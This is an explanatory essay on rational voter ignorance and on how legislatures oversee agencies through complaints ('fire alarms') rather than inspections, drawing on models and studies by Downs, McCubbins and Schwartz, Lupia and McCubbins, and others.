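# Rational ignorance and fire-alarm oversight when officials act too often to watch

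## Why citizens leave most official acts unwatched

Modern government works by delegation. Voters elect legislators, legislators pass laws and set up agencies, and agencies apply the laws to one person or firm at a time. Political scientists call whoever delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. A legislature is therefore both the voters' agent and the principal of the agencies it creates. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe an agent as accountable when the principal can reward or sanction her for her actions. To do that, the principal must know something about what the agent has done, and principals usually know very little.

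Citizens leave most official acts unwatched partly because there are so many. Suppose an agency issues ten million decisions a year, such as fines, tax assessments and refusals of benefits. Reading each one for a minute would take about 167,000 hours, or some 93 working years of 1,800 hours. If the 535 members of the US Congress split the reading equally, each would spend about 312 hours on it, nearly eight full-time weeks, for one agency and without checking any facts. Ten million citizens could read all the decisions in one minute by taking one each, if privacy law let them see the files, but they lack a reason to do it. This is usually called rational ignorance, which means not learning about something because the expected benefit to the learner is too small to justify the time and effort.

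### What information is worth to a voter

The economist Anthony Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, reached this conclusion by applying an ordinary economic rule to politics. A person should gather another piece of information only if its benefit outweighs the resources needed to get it. The main resource is time, since even a free newspaper takes time to read. (Downs set aside what everyone picks up from small talk or the car radio, and asked how much a voter should learn beyond that.) The benefit is harder to estimate. A voter who studies the parties may discover that she was about to support the wrong one, and the discovery is worth the difference between living under the better government and the worse. But she gains that difference only if her vote decides the election, since otherwise the same party takes office however she votes. She therefore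 has to discount the gain by her chance of casting the decisive vote, which is tiny in a large electorate.

The tiny chance that one vote decides the outcome varies by election. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated it for the 2008 US presidential election in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* For each state, they multiplied the probability that a candidate would need the state to win by the probability that its vote would be tied if so. A voter's chance of deciding the election was highest in four states, including New Mexico and Virginia, at about 1 in 10 million. The national average was 1 in 60 million.

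If the better candidate would be worth $10,000 to a voter, and her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, then the expected value of voting for the right candidate instead of the wrong one is $10,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or a tenth of a cent. If she values her time at $20 an hour, that is worth about a fifth of a second of reading. Even this overstates the benefit, because it assumes that reading turns a certainly wrong vote into a certainly right one. A voter who would have guessed right half the time gains at most half as much.

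Downs concluded that most citizens have no good reason to gather political information in order to vote well, and that their ignorance is a sensible response to their situation rather than proof of apathy. He made exceptions for people who enjoy following politics, expect a very close race, or want to sway their neighbours or lobby the government.

The calculation changes for a voter who cares about everyone else. In *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord proves that in a single-level election whose result is open, the chance of casting the decisive vote cannot be much lower than 1 in the number of voters. He assumes only that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak. As the number of citizens grows, the total benefit of a better government rises and the chance of deciding the election falls in proportion, so the two effects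 roughly cancel. If a better president is worth $100 to each of 300 million people, a vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of choosing that president has an expected value of $500 to the country.

The law professor Ilya Somin, writing before the 2004 US election, argues that even a perfect altruist would stay ignorant, because her vote has almost no chance of mattering, however large the benefit to others. But the size of the benefit matters, because the expected value of her vote is that benefit multiplied by the chance that her vote decides the election. A weaker version of the argument holds up better. If twenty hours of study raise her chance of picking the better candidate by ten percentage points, the study is worth $50 to the country, or $2.50 an hour, and she could probably do more good by giving the time to a charity. Even if she did study, she would focus on what separates the candidates,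 and hardly any of the agency's ten million decisions would do that.

### Watching officials as a public good

Suppose a citizen studied the agency anyway. She spends 40 hours on it, worth $800 of her time, and finds a faulty practice. Fixing it saves the public $1 million, or ten cents for each of ten million people. The public as a whole is far better off, but she is $799.90 worse off, and everyone else gains ten cents without doing any work. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and they call the temptation to let someone else provide it free-riding. Cameron and Gordon describe the oversight of politicians as a public good that informed voters supply to uninformed ones, who have little reason to contribute.

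For Downs, this explained why democracies praise informed citizens but have so few of them. A citizen enjoys good government if most other people are well informed, whether or not she is, and she cannot bring it about alone if they are not. Downs therefore called an informed electorate "collectively rational, but individually irrational". Governments normally overcome free-riding by compulsion, as when they tax everyone to pay for defence, but for political knowledge democracies require little more than civics lessons. Downs thought compulsion hopeless here because nobody can easily measure political knowledge or agree on how much each citizen should have, and the intrusion would do more harm than good.

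Publishing more does not solve the problem either. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2025) point out that limited attention determines which facts enter voters' judgements, so people can remain only partly informed even when information is plentiful. *Controlling Collective Attention* models how politicians with something to hide may spread their disclosures thinly over many subjects. Citizens who interpret the scattered data differently then disagree about what it shows and cannot act together. The model concerns politicians who choose what to disclose, but an agency that simply posted its ten million decisions online might produce much the same effect unintentionally.

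### How voters manage with little knowledge

Many political scientists accept that voters know little but argue that this doesn't matter much. One reason is that voters can borrow the conclusions of people who know more. Downs himself thought that party ideologies serve this purpose, since comparing two ideologies is far quicker than comparing two sets of policies. In the best-known test, *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed Californians facing five complicated ballot measures on insurance reform. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed voters.

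Somin doubts that such cues generally work. Opinion leaders tend to hold more extreme views than the public, and they gain standing when a problem looks serious. A voter therefore has to know whom to trust and how far to discount what they say, which takes some of the knowledge the cue was meant to replace. This objection is weakest where the source's interest is obvious, as it was with the insurers.

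Chatbots are now a source of cues as well. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate, and asked it to recommend a party to each. For a slim majority, the recommended party was closer to the voter's views than the one she had chosen, and the gain was larger among people with little interest in politics. Yet the model recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as a standard matching formula did, and it hardly ever recommended two of the smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. A user could not have noticed this from her own single answer, so checking the chatbot's advice still takes far more effort than getting it.

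The other reason for optimism is statistical. In the model presented in *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli 2003), each voter learns almost nothing, but elections can still serve the majority better than a coin toss would.

Voters in the model choose between two options without knowing which is better. Some are partisans who back one side regardless. The rest share an interest, and each gains r if the better option wins. Each of these voters can pay C(x) for a private hint of quality x, which is right with probability ½ + x. A voter keeps improving her hint until the cost of a little more quality equals r multiplied by the probability that all the other votes split evenly. That probability falls towards zero as the electorate grows, and x falls with it.

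The outcome then depends on a race between two quantities. Leaving the partisans aside, N voters with hints of quality x give the better option an expected lead of 2xN votes, while luck moves the result by something like √N votes. The lead wins the race if x shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. Martinelli proves that this turns on the cost of very poor information:

- If the first scrap of information costs nothing at the margin, and the marginal cost also starts to rise from zero slowly enough (formally, C′(0) = C″(0) = 0), the better option wins with a probability that approaches certainty as the electorate grows.
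- If the first scrap costs nothing at the margin but the marginal cost then climbs at a positive, finite rate, the probability settles somewhere between one half and one.
- If even the first scrap has a positive marginal cost, or the marginal cost climbs infinitely fast at the start, the probability falls to one half.

When the cost is x³, the gain is 1 and there are no partisans, each of 101 voters is right 58.2% of the time, and the election goes wrong 4.7% of the time. With 1,001 voters, these figures fall to 53.2% and 2.0%. When the cost is x², the election goes wrong about 26% of the time however many people vote.

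Martinelli thinks the conditions for at least partial success are mild, since everyone runs into some political news and need only pay a little attention to it. *Rational ignorance and voting behavior* (Martinelli 2007) presents a second model, in which voters differ in how easily they can get information. The share who inform themselves falls to zero as the electorate grows. If some people can learn with almost no effort or expense, however, there is an equilibrium in which a small minority keeps learning. Everyone is better off in this equilibrium than in one where nobody learns, although total learning is still generally too low.

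These results show what can happen. In *On Political Information and Culture*, Heese returns to the first model and lets voters lean towards one option before they learn anything. Even when poor information takes almost no effort to get, the model then has a bad equilibrium as well as a good one. In the bad one, so many people vote for the favourite without learning about the options that the race is lopsided and a single vote almost never changes the result, so each voter has little reason to learn more. The favourite wins even when it is the worse option. Which equilibrium a country ends up in depends on what its citizens expect each other to do, which Heese reads as a matter of political culture.

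### Ignorance of policies and ignorance of single acts

All of these replies concern questions that a whole electorate faces together, such as which party should govern or whether the agency should fine drivers more heavily. Parties can take sides on such questions, interest groups can send cues about them, and millions of faint hints can add up to a sound answer. Voters have no such help in judging whether the agency was right to fine a particular driver on a particular day. No party has a position on the case, other voters have no hints to pool because they have never heard of it, and an election would be far too blunt a way to correct a wrong fine. A country could have Martinelli's well-functioning elections and still leave nearly all of its ten million decisions unexamined.

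Someone knows something about each official act. Downs observed that people follow the policies that affect their own income, since most have only one or two sources of income but spend it on many things, so producers tend to lobby harder than consumers. People also learn about some policies incidentally through their work. Bonomi (2026), in *The Division of Understanding*, reports that Dutch workers answer questions about family policy more accurately when the questions match the knowledge they use in their jobs, though this correlation may have other causes. Bonomi adds that employers pay for such knowledge only as far as it helps production, so nobody pays for its value to democracy.

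The person affected by an official act needs even less effort to spot a mistake in it. When the letter arrives, she already knows that she sold the car in March or that the income on the form belongs to someone else. She also has a stronger incentive. If a $200 fine is wrong and an appeal has an even chance of success, objecting is worth $100 to her, a hundred thousand times the tenth of a cent that the voter could expect from doing research. She may not know the rule or what data the agency used, and many people in her position never object. But she knows something relevant, without doing any research, about an act that her representatives have no time to read.

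Fire-alarm oversight, which builds on this fact, begins when an affected or interested party complains. In police-patrol oversight, by contrast, the principal inspects a share of the agent's acts without waiting for a complaint. Both names come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984). Cameron and Gordon call whoever sounds the alarm the sentinel. The sentinel may be the person affected, an interest group, a lawyer, a journalist or a rival official, since what matters to the principal is that someone else has done the work of finding out.

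Software now produces large numbers of official acts. An automated enforcement decision is a penalty, debt, refusal, suspension or removal that software issues, or in effect determines, under a rule. Examples include a speeding fine that a camera system generates and mails, and a demand to repay benefits that an official signs without looking at the file because a computer match has flagged the claimant. When clerks decided such cases by hand, at least one official read each case, but the first person to read an automated decision may be the person it affects.

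## The case for relying on complaints

By the end of the 1960s, many American political scientists thought Congress had lost control of the agencies it had created. Hall and Miler, in *What Happens After the Alarm?* (2008), trace this criticism to writers such as John Bibby and Theodore Lowi. Bibby called oversight Congress's "neglected function" in 1968, and a year later Lowi blamed vague laws that left agencies to settle policy under the influence of interest groups. Congress delegated because agencies could learn far more about pollution or drug safety than legislators could, but that expertise also made their work hard for legislators to review. Because the critics saw little systematic inspection, they concluded that nobody was in charge of the agencies.

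McCubbins and Schwartz replied that the critics had looked only for police patrols. Congress rarely patrolled, but it had also set up fire alarms, which gave other people the means to watch agencies on its behalf. Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, list typical activities of each kind. On patrol, legislators read documents, commission studies, observe agencies in the field and hold hearings. To install fire alarms, they open up agency records, let people challenge decisions in court and make it easier for scattered groups to act together. The argument depends on only two more assumptions, that agencies act as agents of Congress and that its members want to be re-elected, so they seek credit and avoid blame.

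A legislator of this kind has good reason to prefer alarms. If the agency that issues ten million decisions a year gets one in a hundred wrong, a member of the House whose staff read 1,000 files at random would find about ten errors. With 435 House districts, only two or three of those files would concern her own constituents, and she would probably find no error that had hurt any of them. If her staff instead read 1,000 letters from constituents, and only one in five is right, they find 200 errors, all affecting people who would know to credit her for a correction. The letter-writers have also done much of the work. And a constituent with a genuine grievance no longer depends on a 1 in 10,000 chance that a random sample will include her file.

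McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress would neglect patrols but not oversight as a whole, because its members get credit for answering alarms with little effort of their own.

They also made a separate claim, that alarms can serve the public better than patrols. Laws often state their goals so vaguely that an inspector could read a file and not know whether the agency had broken the law. A complaint identifies the disputed act and the person it hurt, and gives Congress an occasion to say what it meant. One example of a law that left a question open, from Magazinnik's slides, is the Affordable Care Act of 2010. It ran to more than 2,400 pages without settling whether patients would have to pay for contraception, and the Department of Health and Human Services decided that by issuing a rule. This second claim needs more support than the first. Legislators may find alarms convenient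 even if many injured people never complain, but the public benefits only if the complaints lead Congress to the violations that matter.

### How procedure installs the alarms

A complaint is most useful if the complainant learns of a decision in time and someone has to respond. McCubbins developed this point with the economist Roger Noll and the political scientist Barry Weingast in two articles, published in 1987 and 1989. In Hall and Miler's summary, legislators often lack the resources to review decisions afterwards, so they settle in advance what an agency must report, who may take part in its decisions and who may sue.

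The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before issuing the final version. Hall and Miler call this notice perhaps the most common fire alarm of all. It gives opponents time to reach a legislator while the agency can still easily change the rule. A public hearing puts objections and evidence on a record that legislators and journalists can read without investigating for themselves. Standing, the legal right to bring a case, lets an injured party sue, and a judge may then correct the agency without any legislator's involvement.

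The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is thin. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must show that the drug is safe and effective, so it has to pay for the trials and hand over the results. If the regulator had to prove the drug harmful instead, the company would benefit from gaps in the evidence and have little reason to fill them.

Legislators can use such rules to favour particular groups. For example, a law can let a power station's neighbours sue, rather than only its owner. The neighbours can then keep watch and defend the law after the legislators who passed it have retired or lost interest. Hall and Miler point out, however, that courts and later majorities can take a favoured group's privileges away. The political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter, whose book *Bending the Rules* appears in Magazinnik's slides, argues that agency officials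 learn to use procedures to their own advantage, and that usually moving first helps them do so.

### Alarms that never ring

An alarm can change what officials do even if nobody ever sounds it. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold made this point about elections, in a passage quoted by Cameron and Gordon. A representative knows that any challenger will search her record for something to use against her. She cannot know which vote a challenger will pick, so she avoids those that would anger her constituents if they heard about them. Arnold concludes that inattentive citizens control her even though they have done nothing. Cameron and Gordon describe a similar effect in the US courts of appeals, where panels of three judges hear cases. A dissent can alert the Supreme Court that the other two judges have departed from its doctrine, so the prospect of a dissent may deter them from doing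 so.

The same logic applies to an official who is tempted to ignore the law. Suppose she gains G by ignoring it and loses S if Congress punishes her. If p is the chance that somebody complains and q is the chance that legislators act on the complaint, she does better to obey when p × q × S is greater than G. With p at one half and q at one fifth, any penalty more than ten times her gain deters her. A patrol that examined one act in a thousand, and punished every violation it found, would need a penalty more than a thousand times her gain. But if p is much lower, with only one injured person in 500 complaining, the alarm deters less than the patrol does.

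Deterrence also makes Congress's control hard to see. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, a 1982 article in *Regulation*, argued that Congress steers agencies through incentives that outsiders seldom notice. Appropriations subcommittees reward helpful agencies with money, and oversight committees influence who gets appointed well before the confirmation hearing. An agency that responds to these incentives gives Congress little cause to hold a hearing. Hearings would therefore be rare whether Congress were fully in control or had given up. Telling these apart requires looking at what happens when an agency strays.

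### Whether oversight changes what agencies do

*Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein, 2018) begins with a case in which oversight seems to have worked. After faulty Firestone tyres had killed more than a hundred people, Congress passed a law in 2000 that required the road-safety agency to build, by mid-2002, a system for analysing accident claims. The agency was slow to act. A House subcommittee summoned its head in 2002 and criticised the delay, and nine months later the agency had completed the first phase. In 2004 it ordered its first recall based on the new data.

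One success could be a coincidence, so Feinstein assembled 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from 1991 to 2012, which he calls infractions. He took them from reports by inspectors general (auditors who work inside agencies), lists of management problems by the Government Accountability Office (GAO, which investigates for Congress), and editorials in two newspapers. For each infraction, he recorded whether Congress held a hearing on it within a year and whether it recurred the year after. Infractions that led to a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar ones that did not. Agencies committed about 656 infractions a year, of which 239 continued or recurred the next year. Feinstein estimates that hearings prevented another 47 from continuing or recurring.

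Committees choose their targets, so the estimate's reliability depends on how similar the infractions they took up were to those they left alone. A problem may also disappear from the data because an auditor stopped writing about it. Still, this is much better evidence than a list of famous hearings, and it suggests Congress can change an agency's behaviour without passing a new law.

Feinstein's data are weaker evidence for fire alarms in particular, because 83% of the infractions were reported by inspectors general, whose job is to look for trouble whether or not anyone has complained. The data mainly show that agencies respond when Congress takes up a problem.

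Committees also don't take up every problem they hear about. In Feinstein's model, a committee considers whether the agency would give in after a hearing before deciding to hold one. If the agency refused, the committee would have to ask Congress for a law to punish it, and Congress might pass one that the committee liked even less than the original problem. A committee whose views differ sharply from those of Congress may therefore decide against a hearing. The data support the broader prediction that hearings are most likely when the views of the committee, Congress and the agency make the threat of a new law believable. This means that a sound complaint can fail for reasons unrelated to its merits.

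### How much oversight Congress carries out

Feinstein counted a median of 221 critical hearings a year in the House and 82 in the Senate. Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, argue that counting hearings misses most oversight. In 2019, for example, the news organisation ProPublica exposed a secret Facebook group in which current and former Border Patrol agents joked about migrants' deaths. The House oversight committee investigated for more than two years and found that the agency had known about the misconduct long before the story was published. The committee published a report but never held a hearing on the group.

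Selin and Moore studied the main oversight committee in each chamber from 1999 to 2021. The two committees held 3,061 oversight hearings, produced 744 investigative reports and received 6,248 documents from the GAO. Only 42% of the reports had any connection to a hearing. Staff from both parties wrote 39% of the reports together, and none of the three activities changed much under divided government, which doesn't fit well with the idea that oversight is mostly a way to attack the other party.

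Some kinds of oversight have nevertheless declined. MacDonald (2023) studied House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearings from 1969 to 2018 and found that oversight fell sharply from the late 1980s, as the committee turned its attention from what officials were doing to the policies. The committee received an average of 271 GAO documents a year under its chair at the start of the period and 87 a year at the end. Kamarck, in *A Congressional Oversight Office*, writes that Congress has largely given up routine patrols and risks losing power to the executive.

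McCubbins and Schwartz could accept most of this, since they expected legislators to avoid patrols. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) agree that committees often use oversight to answer alarms from dissatisfied groups, which makes the committees look good. But Selin and Moore's counts do not separate work that began with a complaint from work that a committee started on its own, so they cannot show that alarms have made up for the lack of patrols. Selin and Moore also see little evidence that congressional review generally makes agencies more responsive, and they cite research in which review led officials to propose more extreme policies or supply misleading information. Feinstein's results are a reason to be less pessimistic about hearings, but hearings are only a small part of what Selin and Moore counted.

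### Whether organised groups are heard first

Even if Congress answers alarms, it may answer some people's far more readily than others'. Hall and Miler observed this closely in a dispute over air pollution. In late 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed stricter limits on smog and soot. Industry groups warned Congress that the rule would destroy jobs, while health and environmental groups defended it. Both sides concentrated on the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee.

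Hall and Miler interviewed 15 of the 22 main lobbyists and asked how often each had contacted each member's office. They counted the arguments each member made for or against the rule in letters to the EPA and in five hearings. They also obtained the environmental side's private ratings of how friendly each member was likely to be, which were drawn up more than a month before the lobbying began. The ratings let them separate members who already agreed with a lobbyist from members the lobbyist had won over.

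Industry lobbyists contacted their allies more than three times as often as uncommitted members and almost six times as often as opponents, and environmental lobbyists did much the same. If they worked mainly by changing minds, they would have focused on the undecided. Allies need no persuading, but they may lack the staff to challenge an agency on the science of soot. Lobbyists told Hall and Miler that they explained the research and drafted questions for hearings, and one described panicked calls from young staffers just before a hearing.

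This help had a measurable effect. A typical supporter of the rule made about one argument for it if the environmental lobbyists never contacted her, and almost four if they contacted her 30 times. For opponents, 30 contacts with industry lobbyists raised the number of arguments from 2.5 to about four, and 80 contacts raised it by ten. Donations from industry made no detectable difference.

Industry had more help to give. Its lobbyists made about twice as many contacts as environmental lobbyists did. They contacted nine members at least 30 times each, while environmental lobbyists contacted only one member more than 30 times. Lobbying also had more effect on committee leaders than on other members, and the chairs of both subcommittees sided with industry. This was a single, unusually prominent dispute, and lobbyists may have contacted members they expected to be active anyway, although Hall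 and Miler found no sign of that in their tests.

Defenders of fire alarms can reply that Congress can make it easier for poorly organised people to complain, and McCubbins and Schwartz counted such measures among the alarms. They can also point out that the environmental groups, with far less money than industry, got their allies to do more, and that industry did not get its way, since President Clinton approved the new standards in June 1997. Patrols also have biases. Selin and Moore observe that legislators who ask the GAO to examine a programme usually want information that fits what they already believe.

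Unequal attention to different groups hardly matters if the question is whether Congress controls the agencies, because legislators may have intended it when they wrote the procedures, but it matters a great deal if the question is whether the public controls them. Hall and Miler worry that legislators' oversight priorities may favour wealthy interests even if their votes do not. These replies also apply only to people represented by some kind of organisation. The children with asthma who stood to gain from cleaner air had lobbyists acting for them, but most people with a grievance against an agency do not.

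### When several legislators share an agency

The second objection is that several committees and hundreds of legislators oversee the same agencies, so each may leave the work to the others. This objection would apply even if every complaint reached Congress. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) shows that overseers can leave the work to each other even when they all want the same thing from the agency.

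In Gailmard's model, two legislative principals, such as committees, oversee one agency carrying out a project. The project costs D = θ − ξ, where θ is its underlying difficulty and ξ is the agency's effort. The committees can see D, but only the agency knows whether a high cost reflects a hard project or a lack of effort. Each committee can pay for an audit that reveals θ with probability π, and both committees learn whatever it reveals.

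Suppose two committees would each gain $10,000 from knowing the truth, and an audit costs $6,000 and succeeds half the time. One audit would be worth $5,000 to each committee, or $10,000 in total, so together they would want at least one. But neither will pay $6,000 alone to gain $5,000, so no audit takes place.

Credit can solve the problem, as McCubbins and Schwartz might have predicted. Gailmard allows for a private benefit, such as good publicity, that goes only to the committee that does the work. If this benefit is worth $4,000, the first audit is worth $9,000 to the committee that pays for it. The second raises the chance of learning the truth from 50% to 75%, which is worth $2,500 to the other committee, or $6,500 with the publicity, so both committees now audit.

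Better audit tools can then make oversight worse. If each audit succeeds 72% of the time, both committees still find an audit just worth paying for, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. At 75%, a second audit adds too little to justify its cost, so one committee stops auditing and relies on the other. The chance of learning the truth falls to 75%, and the committees' combined net benefit drops from about $14,400 to $13,000.

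Gailmard applies the argument to alarms as well as patrols, because a legislator has to spend time on a complaint and may owe a favour to the group that brought it. In the model, committees do as much oversight as they jointly want for some costs and benefits and less for others, so it does not prove that Congress neglects oversight. The pessimists of the 1960s and McCubbins and Schwartz could each be right about different agencies.

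Feinstein recommends the opposite: giving more agencies several overseers. If one committee has exclusive control of an agency and prefers not to embarrass it, nobody holds a hearing, but a second committee with different views might. The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Gailmard assumes committees that agree, while Feinstein considers committees that disagree. An additional overseer is most useful when its views differ from those of the first.

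Individual complaints largely avoid the shared-principal problem. A constituent writes to her own representative, who gets all the credit for helping. Hall and Miler cite the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who argued that legislators intervene mainly in individual cases because voters can easily see who helped them. Voters find it much harder to trace a better agency policy to any one legislator. A representative can therefore earn more gratitude by getting one mistaken fine cancelled than by fixing the practice that produced it.

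### The decisions the argument had in mind

The 1984 argument works best for decisions like the EPA's rule. An agency makes relatively few of them and announces each one in advance. Everyone affected can read the same text, so one steel company can object on behalf of the others. The sentinels are organisations that employ people who read such proposals and know which legislators to call. Industry reportedly spent more than $40 million on lobbying over the air-quality rule alone.

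The agency with ten million decisions a year spreads its errors among people who do not know one another. If 1% of its decisions are wrong and each costs somebody $200, 100,000 people lose a total of $20 million a year. A trade association that expected a single rule to cost its members that much would have good reason to hire lobbyists. But these people receive separate letters, usually with no chance to comment beforehand, and cannot tell from them that thousands of others have received the same wrong demand. Spread evenly, they come to about 230 in each House district. Even if all of them wrote to their representatives, each office could handle its share one letter at a time, as ordinary casework.

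## Which complaints carry information, and which errors never produce one

A congressional office that receives 230 letters about wrong demands will also receive letters about correct ones. Some of the people complaining about correct demands will have misread the rule, and others will hope that a forceful letter gets them out of a debt they owe. McCubbins and Schwartz explained why a legislator would rather wait for complaints than look for problems herself, but she still has to decide which complaints to believe.

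Ten years later, McCubbins returned to this problem with the political scientist Arthur Lupia in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994). They start from the observation that anyone who reports to a legislator has an opportunity to lie. Whether the legislator can learn anything from the report depends on whether that person also has a motive to lie.

### A model of whom to believe

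Their model has two players, a legislature and a sentinel. An agency proposes a new policy, and the legislature must either accept it or keep the existing one. Both policies are points on a line, and each player wants the outcome closest to its favourite point. The sentinel knows where the proposal lies. The legislature does not, and it may not know what the sentinel wants either.

The sentinel moves first, telling the legislature, truthfully or not, that the proposal is "better" or "worse" for it than the existing policy. A verifier, such as an auditor or a rival sentinel, then reveals the proposal's true position with probability v and otherwise reveals nothing. If the verifier exposes a lie, the sentinel receives a penalty t, so the expected penalty for lying is t × v. The legislature can also spend resources to inspect the proposal directly, which is the model's version of a police patrol.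 Finally, it accepts or rejects the proposal.

Suppose the line runs from 0 to 100, the existing policy is at 60 and the legislature would most like 40, so any proposal between 20 and 60 is an improvement. If t = 10 and v = 0.3, the sentinel's expected penalty for lying is 3, and she benefits from a lie only if she gains more than that. The most she can gain by changing the outcome is the distance between the two policies, so she has no reason to lie about a proposal within 3 points of 60. The legislature can therefore rule out a proposal between 60 and 63 when she reports "better", and one between 57 and 60 when she reports "worse".

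By itself, the penalty does not ensure that the message is true, and it is weakest where the stakes are highest. A sentinel who wants the policy at 90 would gain 30 points by passing off a proposal at 90 as an improvement. The verifier would expose her three times in ten, so her expected gain would be 21 points, and stopping her would take a penalty of 70.

### Four reasons to believe a complaint

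Four conditions can help the legislature learn from a sentinel: a penalty for lying, costly action, similar preferences and the possibility of verification. Lupia and McCubbins find that, except in a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient. But if all four are missing, the legislature learns nothing from the sentinel's message. If inspection is also too expensive, the legislature effectively gives up control of the decisions it delegates.

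An agency's effort to make a proposal tells the legislature something because people seldom work for something they don't value. In the model, if the burden of making a proposal is 5 points for the agency, the legislature can infer that the proposal would move policy by more than 5, since a smaller change would not have been worth the effort. Congress sometimes increases this burden deliberately. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to design testing requirements for a chemical before it could write a rule to regulate it, so a proposed rule was a sign that the agency took the chemical seriously.

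Similar preferences matter because a sentinel who wants what the legislature wants has no reason to mislead it. The legislature can believe her if it is certain that she shares its preferences, and should ignore her if it is certain that she wants the opposite outcome and she risks no penalty. Usually it is unsure and has to give her message partial weight. If it trusts the wrong sentinel, it may accept a proposal that it would have rejected if it had heard nothing.

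A verifier may reveal the truth, and the prospect of being checked gives the sentinel a reason to tell it. Congress can create verifiers, as it did in 1921 when it set up the GAO to check agencies' accounts. It can also rely on rival lobbyists, who compete for a few minutes of a legislator's time and may not get another meeting if they mislead her.

These conditions suit lobbyists better than private citizens. In *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on the model, Bawn (1994) points out that organised groups, unlike unorganised ones, expect to need Congress again and so have a reputation to protect. Bawn also doubts that similar preferences will often help. Legislators and agencies answer to both sides of a dispute, so their views usually fall between those of the groups that gain from a regulation and those that lose from it. Congress knows this and should expect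 slanted reports from either side.

A driver who contests a $200 fine is in an even weaker position than Bawn's unorganised group. She wants the fine cancelled whether or not she was speeding, and she may never write to the agency again. A formal penalty for false complaints would have to be large. If reviewers catch three false denials in ten, and a successful lie saves her $200, she can expect to save $140 by lying, so the penalty must exceed about $467 to deter her. A penalty that large would also frighten people with honest complaints who fear that reviewers will not believe them.

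She has an advantage over the lobbyist because her claim is easier to verify. An official can check in minutes whether she sold the car in March, whereas two sides can argue for years about how many jobs a smog rule will destroy. Cameron and Gordon similarly conclude that voters can learn a great deal from a challenger's accusations against an incumbent, but only if checking them takes almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss the accusations as fake, and voters will often disregard them.

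### True alarms can ring too often

A whistleblower who never lies may still complain too much. *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, 2014) studies this problem in a model of the US courts. A lower court decides a case, perhaps against the wishes of a higher court. A whistleblower, such as a dissenting judge, can alert the higher court, which then decides whether a review is worth its time. Because a review reveals all the facts, a false alarm would achieve nothing, and the whistleblower never sends one. Every alarm therefore reports a real violation, but some of the violations are minor.

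Suppose the harm from the lower court's bad rulings is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The burden of reviewing a case also varies evenly from 0 to 100, and the higher court reviews a case when the harm it expects exceeds that burden. If the whistleblower dissents only when the harm is at least 60, the average harm in the cases where she dissents is 80, so the higher court reviews 80% of them. If she dissents whenever the harm is at least 20, the average harm falls to 60 and the review rate to 60%. The worst rulings then escape review 40% of the time instead of 20%, because the higher court cannot tell them from milder ones until it reviews them.

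The lower court takes advantage of this. Up to a point, a whistleblower who is more willing to dissent deters more bad rulings. Beyond that point, each additional dissent weakens the threat, and the lower court complies less than it would if she kept quiet about minor matters. Beim and colleagues show that this happens even when the whistleblower shares the higher court's preferences and costs exactly, because she considers what a review of the case at hand would achieve and ignores the damage to the credibility of other dissents. Beim and colleagues compare this result with research on money laundering, in which moderate fines for banks that fail to report suspicious payments worked better than very high ones.

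Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec later tested the theory on real dissents in *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2016). After a panel of a US court of appeals decides a case, the full court can vote to rehear it, which happens in about 1% of cases. The study compared every case that the full courts voted to rehear between 1986 and 2002 with a random sample of the rest. The chance of a rehearing was 3% when the dissenting judge was ideologically far from the two judges in the majority, and 17% when she was very close to them. Judges apparently pay more attention to a colleague who rarely has reason to object. But cases that divide like-minded judges may also be more important or more difficult, so the dissent itself may not account for the whole difference.

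An agency can use the same reasoning only if it knows something about who is complaining. It may know that a particular charity sends in only strong cases, but it knows nothing similar about a driver writing for the first time, so it gives her complaint the average credibility of everyone else's. Each person who complains about a trivial matter slightly lowers that average and has no reason to care about the effect on other people's complaints.

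### Errors that nobody reports

Some serious errors produce no complaint at all. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, give examples of the two kinds of error that different agencies can make. A welfare office may refuse a deserving claimant or pay an unqualified one. A family service may break up a healthy family or leave a child with abusive parents. A claimant or parent wronged by the decision has a reason to complain, but one who wrongly benefits has a reason to stay silent. Abusive parents who keep custody will not report the error, and the child may be unable to.

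Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, argue that a principal who hears much more about one kind of mistake will respond with lopsided rules of control, which make regulation biased and inconsistent. Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998), in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, add that this happens when the signals are coarse and the tools of oversight are simple compared with what the agency regulates. For example, a legislator who receives a complaint that a drug is dangerous does not learn from it how many people the drug has saved.

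Drug approval also shows that the silent error can be the strict one. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a harmful drug, injured patients and newspapers will complain, but if it delays a good one, the patients it would have helped may never find out. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on a website that campaigns against the agency's methods, quotes the former FDA official Henry Miller, who says that a single mistaken approval can ruin an official's career and that officials therefore often decide defensively. This is a critic's testimony, and the companies whose drugs are waiting do complain. But the patients, like the taxpayer who funds a mistaken benefit, are silent because they don't know that the mistake has happened.

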